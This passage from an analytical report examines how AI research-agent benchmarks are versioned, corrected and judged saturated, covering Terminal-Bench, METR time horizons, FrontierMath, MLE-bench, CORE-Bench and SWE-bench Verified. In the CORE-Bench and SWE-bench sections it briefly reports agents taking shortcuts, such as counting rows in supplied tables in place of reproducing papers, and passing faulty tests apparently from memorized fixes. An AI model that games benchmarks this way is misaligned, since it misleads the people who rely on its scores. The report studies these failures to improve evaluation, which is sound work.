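| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The best-fitting straight line gives a version 2.1 score of about 69.8 plus 0.42 times the version 3.0 score. It fits these six models to within 2 points, but it would convert a perfect score on version 3.0 to 112% on version 2.1.

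A maintainer can avoid impossible results by converting the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, instead of the percentages. In the two-agent example, this changes the converted score only from 75.6 to 75.2. But if the new agent scored 95 on version 2, the straight line would give 107.8 and the log-odds would give 97.9. The log-odds result is possible, but it is still a guess because neither linking agent scored in that range.

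Linking also assumes that both versions measure the same ability. Grok 4.5 fell from second of the six on version 2.1 to fourth on version 3.0. Version 3.0 covers more work outside coding, so the two versions may measure somewhat different abilities. The change in rank could also be luck, since Grok led the next two models by less than a point on version 2.1. A single conversion line can't show which explanation is right, because it always keeps agents in the same order.

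Linking is easier to defend when the new version only corrects errors. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor points out that many new versions contain entirely new tasks, and he wanted a Terminal-Bench 2.1 that would only fix the known faults. The team released such a version in May 2026, with the same 89 tasks.

A maintainer should choose linking agents that range from weak to strong and run each new leader on both versions while the old one still works. The maintainer can then measure the leader's score on the old version instead of extrapolating it.

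### METR's two revisions

METR has revised its time horizons once by changing the tasks and once by changing the calculation. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

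| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR had also moved to different evaluation software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems to separate the software's effect from that of the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with both systems. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

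The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so progress looked faster, with the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropping from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

For the period since 2024, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days and the new ones gave 89, so the revision shortened the estimate by 20 days. Some readers treated the revision as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calls the faster estimate of AI progress the most relevant news for people who follow AI, and contrasts it with METR's older figure of seven months. That figure covers the years since 2019, so most of the difference between it and 89 days comes from the choice of period.

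To cover the period since 2019, METR combined its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the trend mixes results from two sets of tasks.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, which it explained later that month in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). To estimate a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its results:

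$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software had included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve too flat.

Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's 50% horizon, so a curve that is too flat overestimates that horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. With $\beta = 1$, its horizon is 8 hours. With $\beta = 0.9$, it is 9.3 hours, or 17% longer. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The task results were the same, so METR didn't need to rerun or regrade anything.

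The correction was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. When METR used only its private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's corrected time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. METR attributes the drop mainly to a few public research-engineering tasks that the model had done very well on, apparently without having memorized them.

METR's version numbering is easier to criticise, because the values from before and after the fix have the same label, Time Horizon 1.1. Anyone who finds the figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 can't tell from the label that it is out of date. A new number, such as 1.1.1 or 1.2, would have prevented this confusion.

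### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch AI had been correcting FrontierMath for months before it issued a second version. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes fixes made in January 2026 to two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the saved answers and gave credit to five model entries. The other had a mistake in the question, so Epoch corrected it and reran the problem for every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Two of those models solved it.

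The 10% cutoff saved money, but weaker models kept a result from the faulty question. With 48 private problems, that could make their scores wrong by about 2 points. Epoch called the repaired benchmark 1.1.4, although under Terminal-Bench's rules a corrected question would have changed the first number in the version. Users therefore need to know which rules a maintainer follows to interpret a version number.

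The larger revision began with an AI-assisted audit. On 11 May, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow a human review. This gave readers a month to treat the old scores with caution before version 2 came out on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

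Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly similar. The correction therefore mattered mainly to people who need accurate scores, not just rankings.

The size of the increase is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the corrections. Corrections alone could barely produce an increase this large. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems, and Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all of them afterwards, it would have reached 29 of the 41 private problems in version 2, or 70.7%.

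Some of the increase may therefore come from luck or different test settings, especially since the blog combined figures from several sources. To measure the effect of the corrections properly, Epoch would need to run the same model with the same settings on both versions and publish the results for each problem.

### How often to update

The best argument for frequent updates is that a benchmark can change even when its maintainer leaves it alone. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.0 used fixed software images, but nine tasks still changed because they depended on material from the internet. Another eight gave some valid approaches too little time or computing power. In all, version 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Most agents the team tested on both versions scored higher on version 2.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1%.

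But every new version creates work for people who use the scores. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 4.0 in nine months. Vals AI switched its index to version 4.0, archived its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard and stopped running the old version on new models. Anyone who wants to follow progress across the switch must link scores from the two versions or find the old agents and rerun them.

Adding a task to a research benchmark changes its scores more when the benchmark has few tasks. *MLRC-Bench* tests agents on recent machine-learning competitions. It started with seven, and its maintainers plan to keep adding more. On the original seven, the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. If that figure is a plain average, adding an eighth competition on which the agent made no progress would lower it to 8.1%.

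Frequent corrections also give companies with ranked models more chances to bias the benchmark in their favor by reporting errors selectively. Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, contributed to the fixes for 11 of the 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its reports were useful, and nothing suggests that it chose them to help its own models. The maintainer should still check the other tasks just as carefully.

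Early users can accept constant change if they know about it. Shaw (2026) published the new tasks in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* as an alpha release that would keep changing for months, and noted that users could update their entries by running only new or significantly changed tasks. Such frequent changes would not suit a safety team that needs to compare this year's model with last year's.

For research agents, the best compromise is to publish errors immediately but issue major versions rarely. The maintainer can announce a confirmed error the same day, then drop the task or regrade the saved outputs within weeks, because neither takes much computing power. Changes that require rerunning the agents can wait for a major version, issued once or twice a year.

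Saving up the reruns doesn't necessarily reduce the compute they need. Rerunning ten agents three times on each of ten repaired MLE-bench tasks takes 7,200 GPU-hours, whether the maintainer does it in one batch or ten. The advantage of a single batch is that users have to deal with one new version instead of ten.

Leaving a leaking task in the ranking for a year has no such justification. MLE-bench's maintainers could have kept the old leaderboard for comparison and published beside it a second medal rate that excluded the four leaking competitions.

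### What a change log must contain

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated list of updates, but the entry for the March fix states only that METR had corrected a regularization mistake. Epoch's entry from January 2026 is more useful because it names the models whose scores changed. A complete log would include the following:

- **The version number and date**, with the rule that decides which figure rises. Every correction that can change a score needs a new number, even if the tasks stay the same.
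- **Each task that changed**, the fault and the repair. For private tasks, the maintainer can give the type of fault without revealing the question.
- **Changes outside the tasks**, such as new time limits, token budgets, evaluation software or statistical methods.
- **The treatment of every existing result**. Readers need to know which ones the maintainer reused, regraded or reran, and which ones it left uncorrected.
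- **Scores on both versions for the same agents**, with margins of error. If the software changed as well as the tasks, the log should give the effect of each separately, as METR did in January.
- **The source of each error report**, including whether the person works for a ranked company, and which tasks the maintainer then checked.
- **Known faults that remain**, with an estimate of how many points each could add or remove and a date for the repair. MLE-bench's list describes the faults but gives no date.
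- **A link to the old version and its scores**. Epoch still has a page for the first version of FrontierMath, so readers can trace an old claim to the problems and settings behind it.

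## Recognising saturation

Correcting errors keeps a benchmark accurate, but as agents improve, the leaders may eventually all score about the same. The maintainer then has to find out whether they have mastered the tasks or whether the benchmark can't distinguish between them.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close together but not near the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model scores clearly higher than the rest, but a saturated benchmark leaves too little room for that to happen.

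Neither condition depends on human performance. On PaperBench, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% on three papers, so an agent that scored 60% on the same papers would beat them and still leave 40 points for ranking better agents. Agents' scores can also cluster well below human level. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition because they are often missing or measured inconsistently.

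### The saturation index

To measure how tightly the top scores cluster, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, written as fractions, and the benchmark has $n$ tasks, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n^{0.5}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}.$$

The ratio of the gap to its standard error then gives the index:

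$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

An index of 1 means the top five scores are identical. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

This standard error uses $\sqrt{n}$ where the usual formula uses $n$. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen test examples to several hundred thousand, and under the usual formula the largest would have had tiny standard errors and looked unsaturated almost automatically. With the square root, 75 tasks count as 8.7 and 10,000 count as 100. This is a compromise, not an estimate of how much information the tasks contain.

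In March 2026 the leader of MLE-bench's main board had a medal rate of 64.44% and the fifth entry had 61.33%. With 75 competitions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6444 \times 0.3556 + 0.6133 \times 0.3867}{8.66}} \approx 0.232.$$

The gap is 0.0311, so $R$ is 0.134 and the index is 0.98. Using the full sample size of 75 reduces the standard error to 0.079, which raises $R$ to 0.39 and lowers the index to 0.86. MLE-bench is highly saturated by either calculation.

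Yet the leader was still missing more than a third of the medals. The top five entries won medals only 40% to 47% of the time on the 15 hardest competitions, against 77% to 80% on the 22 easiest. Pro² Agent's later score of 70.7%, though unverified, also suggests there was room to improve on the leader's score, so the evidence as a whole points to stagnation.

The index can't establish whether a benchmark is saturated, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. Systems that score close to the leader therefore count as close to the ceiling, whether the scores are around 60% or 99%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise the problem. They give LiveBench an index of 0.99 but describe it as stagnant, because its top scores were only about 79%.

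MLE-bench's own history shows how temporary a high index can be. Going by the dates listed on the main board, the index would have moved like this:

| Date | First | Fifth | Index | Index with full sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 43.6% | 34.2% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| End of December 2025 | 59.6% | 44.0% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Early March 2026 | 64.4% | 61.3% | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Declaring MLE-bench saturated in October, at 0.85, would have been premature, because the record rose by 21 points in the next four months.

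### Why small benchmarks look saturated

A benchmark with fewer tasks has a larger standard error, so it needs a wider gap between the first- and fifth-place scores to have a low index. The next table gives the gap that would bring the index below 0.7 when top scores are around 60%.

| Tasks | Example of this size | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | RE-Bench | 25 points |
| 20 | PaperBench | 20 points |
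| 39 | CORE-Bench 1.1 | 17 points |
| 75 | MLE-bench | 14 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 9 points |
| 10,000 | ImageNet's second test set | 4 points |

Most benchmarks for research agents will therefore look saturated for much of their lives, even while scores are rising quickly. This is partly correct, because 20 tasks can't separate agents that are a few points apart. But the square root exaggerates the problem, and so does treating the two scores as independent, since agents attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. If MLE-bench's first and fifth agents, with one run each, had got different results on only 15 of the 75 competitions, the standard error of the gap would have been about 5 points, compared with 8 from the usual formula, which assumes independence, and 23 from the one with the square root.

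Using the full sample size creates the opposite problem. If five equally able agents have scores that vary independently, chance alone puts the top score an average of 2.3 standard errors above the lowest. That makes $R$ about 1.6 and the index about 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the agents are equally able. The math benchmark Math-500, where the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, has an index of 0.92 with the square root and 0.14 without it.

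When Akhtar and colleagues used the full sample size, only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same band of the index, though most moved just one band and their order changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one has passed a threshold.

### What makes benchmarks saturate

Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. Using the full sample size in the formula would have lowered every index, so the "nearly half" figure depends on the choice of formula.

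Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that predicted a high index. When they considered all the properties together, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors. Older benchmarks had higher indices, and benchmarks with larger test sets had lower ones. However, the index is calculated partly from test set size, so part of the effect of size follows from the formula.

The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. The team's selection criteria could have hidden a stronger trend. They required recent leaderboard data and, for benchmarks found in developers' reports, appearances in at least five of those reports. These criteria probably excluded old benchmarks that everyone had abandoned.

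Several other explanations weakened once the team considered age. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but not significantly so after correcting for age. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Hidden test data made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Expert-written benchmarks seemed less saturated than others of a similar age, which is encouraging for PaperBench and others like it.

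None of the 60 benchmarks was for AI research agents. The closest were agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, so the findings are precedents for research-agent benchmarks rather than direct evidence about them.

### The Benchmark Health Index

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores benchmarks on three measures, weighted roughly equally: how well a benchmark separates models (discrimination), how far their scores are from the maximum (headroom), and how many capable models report results on it (impact). It covers 158 benchmarks, using data from the technical reports of 117 models.

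Unlike the saturation index, the headroom measure generally compares scores with the maximum possible score instead of the best so far, so it would distinguish a cluster of scores at 60% from one at 99%. But the combined index can hide a lack of headroom. AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, had very little headroom (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1) and still ranked 16th of 158, because it separated models fairly well and many developers reported results on it. A maintainer should therefore read the three measures separately.

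The discrimination measure also does not account for sampling error. It counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. If all models score between 94% and 98%, a difference of a tenth of a point is enough.

As a check, the team compared seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated with five still in active use. The saturated group averaged 0.225 and the active group 0.605. This is weak confirmation, because the team chose the active group partly for its presence in recent reports, which also raises the index's impact score. Some of the team work at Alibaba, which develops models that these benchmarks rank.

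### When the tasks become too short

A time horizon has no maximum score, so it can't approach 100%. METR's measurements reached a different kind of ceiling once models could do tasks longer than almost any in the suite.

METR had anticipated this in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which noted that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite of January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 5 would take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR has said that none would take more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

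A benchmark with only a few long tasks can miss a twofold difference between two models' time horizons. In the simplest form of the curve METR fits to its results, with $\beta = 1$, a model with a 20-hour horizon should succeed on 56% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 40-hour horizon on 71%. With five pass-or-fail tasks, each success rate has a standard error of more than 20 points, which is larger than the gap between the models. Shorter tasks separate them even less, with expected success rates of 83% and 91% on four-hour tasks.

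Repeating the tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a model often gets the same result every time. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Running five tasks six times each is therefore only a little more informative than running them once.

The estimate then depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

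Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to create fast enough. In March 2026, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

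METR published a new suite in November, alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the January 2026 suite, not to METR's work in general.

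The open-ended tasks suggest that models can do nearly everything the old suite tested and still lack abilities that research requires. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### How long benchmarks last

The host of Epoch AI's podcast said that most benchmarks last a matter of months and very good ones a year or two. The dates below broadly agree, though they don't all mark the same event, because maintainers and commentators use different tests for when a benchmark stops being useful.

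| Benchmark | Released | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | November 2023 | Saturated in the winter of 2025, by Greg Burnham's estimate | About 2 years |
| CORE-Bench | Autumn 2024 | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on version 1.1 in 2026 | Under 2 years |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | Top five within 3.1 points by March 2026, at 61% to 64% | 17 months to stagnation |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | Best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% by spring 2026 | Not saturated by then |
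| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 | About 14 months |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | Notice about the 16-hour limit in May 2026 | Just over 3 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026, or 62.7% in the standard scaffold | Under 6 months, or not yet |

The figures for Humanity's Last Exam come from Understanding AI. Scores on the exam may level off well below 100%, because many of its questions are probably faulty.

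FrontierMath Tier 4 was less durable than its 14-month life suggests. Its best score at launch was about 5%, but faulty problems kept scores down for the first 11 months. After Epoch released the corrected version in June 2026, the benchmark lasted only three more months.

ARC-AGI-3 could saturate at either of two times, depending on which scaffold is used. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize does not regard a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence, since closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. High scores on a valid benchmark show that models can do its tasks, and any larger claim needs separate evidence.

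Burnham argues that even a benchmark that is saturated on release, as MirrorCode partly was, is worth having because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. But a benchmark on which all agents score 98% doesn't help a developer choose between them.

### Warning signs and a rule set in advance

A maintainer can often see saturation coming before the top scores converge:

- Few tasks still separate the leaders. If the top five agents all pass 45 of 75 tasks and all fail another 20, the ranking depends on the remaining 10.
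- Every agent fails the same tasks. These may be broken, in which case the real ceiling is lower than 100% and the agents are closer to it than they seem.
- New records come from extra hardware, extra time or a tuned scaffold, while new models in the common scaffold barely improve.
- Developers leave the benchmark out of their reports on new models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found this pattern among the benchmarks they classed as saturated.
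- On a benchmark that measures task length, the margin of error grows with each new model.

Akhtar and colleagues advise maintainers to decide, while designing a benchmark, how they will revise or retire it. A maintainer who waits until scores have converged will face pressure from the top-ranked developer to keep the ranking and from its competitors to end it.

Each of the rule's two conditions needs a test. For the first, the maintainer can compare the first- and fifth-ranked agents task by task every three months, using only verified entries and no more than one from each developer. If the two agents' results differ on $d$ of the $n$ tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about $\sqrt{d}/n$, and a gap of less than two standard errors is too small to separate them. With 75 tasks and different results on 15, two standard errors is about 10 points. Separating agents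 5 points apart would take about 300 tasks if their results differed on the same proportion of tasks.

For the second condition, the maintainer needs a ceiling that doesn't depend on the current leader's score. The best estimate is the share of tasks that reviewers have confirmed to be possible and correctly graded. A leader within 5 points of that ceiling is near enough for most purposes.

| Can the first and fifth agents be separated? | Is the leader near the ceiling? | Diagnosis | Next step |
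|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Working | Check again in three months |
| Yes | Yes | Close to saturation | Warn users and plan for the end |
| No | No | Stagnation, or too few tasks | Inspect tasks that every agent fails; add runs or tasks |
| No | Yes | Saturation | Begin the review promised at launch |

The maintainer should wait for the same diagnosis at two checks in a row before acting on it. MLE-bench's index fell from 0.85 to 0.65 in two months, so acting on a single reading could have led to a needless review. The March 2026 scores count as stagnation under this rule.

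Waiting for saturation leaves too little time to prepare a replacement. The record on MLE-bench rose by about 3 points a month between October 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, if building a successor took six months, a maintainer would have to start when the top score was about 18 points below the ceiling. Progress also comes in jumps, such as the one Burnham describes when reasoning models arrived, so an earlier start is safer.

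The maintainer of a benchmark like METR's can publish an exact time horizon only when a minimum number of tasks are longer than the estimate. With a minimum of ten, METR would have stopped publishing exact horizons at some point between 8 hours, where it had 31 tasks of that length or longer, and 16 hours, where it had five. It would have reported only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and perhaps for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was 12 hours.

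## Keeping, revising or retiring a saturated benchmark

Once a benchmark is saturated, its maintainer can keep it, repair it or retire it, which means telling people publicly to stop using it for a stated purpose. The usual choice is to retire it and build a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues call this habit "retire-and-replace" and argue that it discards useful information, because accuracy is only one of the things a benchmark can measure. Four questions can guide the decision:

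| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score valid? | Go to the next question | Repair the tasks and rescore the agents; if repair is impossible, retire the benchmark |
| Does it still separate the systems that users compare? | Keep the ranking | Close the ranking and go to the next question |
| Does another measure on the same tasks still inform users? | Publish that measure | Go to the next question |
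| Does anyone rely on the score? | Keep it as a minimum standard, or give users time to move | Retire it and archive the results |

The validity check comes first because faults in the benchmark affect the answer to every later question. Fixing them can spread the leading scores out again, and comparing agents' costs means little if the cheaper agent found the task answers in a file.

### What strong agents exposed in CORE-Bench

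An early sign of CORE-Bench's saturation came from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who ran its hardest level with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and scored close to the maximum after correcting a few grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then reviewed the logs of their best agents and found faults of five kinds in the 45 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asked for the highest value on an axis, and the key had the lowest |
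| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asked for the accuracy on a test dataset without naming the dataset |
| Grading error | 7 | The grader wanted the rounded value from a figure and rejected the exact value from the output file |
| Impossible task | 4 | The agent had to download data from a dead link |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent could count rows in a supplied table instead of reproducing the paper |

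Of the 45 tasks, 31 had errors, shortcuts or both. Fifteen had errors, and four of those also had shortcuts. The team removed 16 of the 31 faulty tasks, edited the other 15 and added ten new ones, so version 1.1 has 39 tasks.

Weaker agents had rarely revealed these faults because they often failed while installing conflicting software versions, before a shortcut or a wrong answer key could matter. The team's own checks missed another fault, a task whose answer varied from run to run, because all three runs during construction had given the same answer. Three runs are too few to rule out such variation. If a task gives its usual answer 80% of the time, three runs will agree about half the time.

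Saturation is therefore a good time to audit a benchmark again, but maintainers don't have to wait for it. They could have found some of the faults before release by testing every download link and searching the supplied files for the expected answers.

The benchmark remained saturated after the repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Five other set-ups, all using OpenAI models in the company's Codex scaffold, solved 38 (97.4%), although the paper's text gives the number of such set-ups as four. The 95% confidence interval for 38 out of 39 is 87% to 99.5%, so the benchmark can't rank these agents by accuracy.

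Nadgir and colleagues also built a suite of 19 tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered. Ten are from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Two of the 12 Codex set-ups they tested solved every task, and the fifth-ranked solved 17. They conclude that the saturation extends to other fields.

That conclusion is plausible, but 19 tasks are weak evidence for it. With so few tasks, a gap of two, or 10.5 percentage points, could be luck or a real difference. The new suite also keeps CORE-Bench's format, so it tests whether agents can reproduce papers in other fields but not whether they can do other kinds of research.

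### What cost, reliability and scaffolds added

Some of the top scorers differed clearly in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. A laboratory that reproduces hundreds of papers would care more about that saving than about solving one more task out of 39. Costs depend on prices and on whether the scaffold caches (stores and reuses) earlier text, which CORE-Agent doesn't do, so a maintainer should publish token counts alongside dollar costs, with the date of the prices.

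Reliability added less. Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex agents five more times each and found that the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Near the top of the scale this is almost inevitable. If an agent's average pass rate is $\bar p$, the chance that two runs of the same task give different verdicts is at most

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

At 85% accuracy this limit is about 26%, and at 97% it is only 6%. Consistency therefore saturates along with accuracy.

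The team also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, although failed commands did not predict failed tasks. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide for a buyer deciding which results to check. This finding doesn't help the buyer choose between agents, since no agent's confidence scores clearly beat guessing.

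The scaffold comparisons showed differences that were not visible in the total scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It failed seven tasks in each scaffold, so it must have failed only one task in both.

Judging by the logs, such differences may arise partly from how agents respond to problems. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it, but 68% of the time when they abandoned the paper's code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests it doesn't arise just because harder tasks force more rewrites. Agents fixed the problem directly in 82% of cases with Codex and 49% with CORE-Agent.

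Unequal test conditions make the scaffold rankings harder to interpret. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and more retries. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, and in one of them Opus 4.6 had already calculated the right answer. The different time limits may therefore partly explain why Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code. A maintainer who keeps a benchmark to compare scaffolds has to give them all the same time and retry limits.

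### The randomised study

Nadgir and colleagues also measured whether an agent helps people reproduce papers. They chose 20 papers, ten award-winning ones from machine learning and ten from the social sciences, and picked one result from each. Five people then attempted ten papers each, five papers alone and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex, for a total of 50 sessions of up to three hours each. When working alone, they could search the web but not use generative AI.

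Some papers take longer than others, and some people work faster. To allow for both, the team fitted the model

$$\log(\text{duration}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{alone} + \gamma_{\text{paper}} + \delta_{\text{person}} + \varepsilon,$$

where "alone" is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for a session with it. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.7485, and $e^{0.7485}$ is 2.11, so working alone took 2.11 times as long. With the reported standard error of 0.092, the 95% interval is roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

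The true benefit may be larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions ran into the time limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, a person started the agent and it did all the work, so the result is closer to the time saved by delegating the work than to the benefit of working together.

All five participants co-wrote the study. They knew when they had the agent and may have expected it to help. They also chose the papers to attempt, though nobody attempted one they had seen during selection. OpenAI, whose agent they tested, supplied computing credits. The team published session logs so outsiders can look for signs of bias.

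The papers were easier to reproduce than average in some respects. Each had to have available code and data, use Python or R, and be expected to take less than 45 minutes of computing time. Award-winning papers may also have better documentation. At least one session matched the published result for 18 of the 20 papers, but the team had no independently verified results to check against. The study also didn't measure what people learn from reproducing a paper themselves.

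The study shows what a maintainer can measure once accuracy is saturated, but it used different papers and tested only one agent, so it doesn't show that CORE-Bench itself is still useful. Ranking agents this way would also be difficult, because a 10% difference in speed is 0.095 on the logarithmic scale, about the size of the standard error.

Based on the four questions, CORE-Bench's accuracy ranking should be closed, but version 1.1 is worth keeping to compare cost and scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues still call the benchmark active and plan to update it as they find more faults.

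### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had more serious validity problems. OpenAI, which had created the set of 500 tasks, announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

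It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 82, had serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. For one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never gave that name, so many working fixes failed.
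- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs and the task description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 362 of which OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the whole set.

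If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model passed at least 51 of them. It may have guessed the names the tests expected or remembered them from training. OpenAI had found evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it.

Repairing the tests would not have removed that advantage, because the bugs and their fixes were already public. Adding a second measure on the same tasks would not have helped either. The software maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) rejected bad code that had passed the tests, but a maintainer would still accept a good fix that a model had memorized. Retiring the benchmark as a ranking of leading models was therefore right.

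### The replacement that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, a Scale AI benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI tested it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, but its announcement didn't describe a similar audit of the new benchmark's tests.

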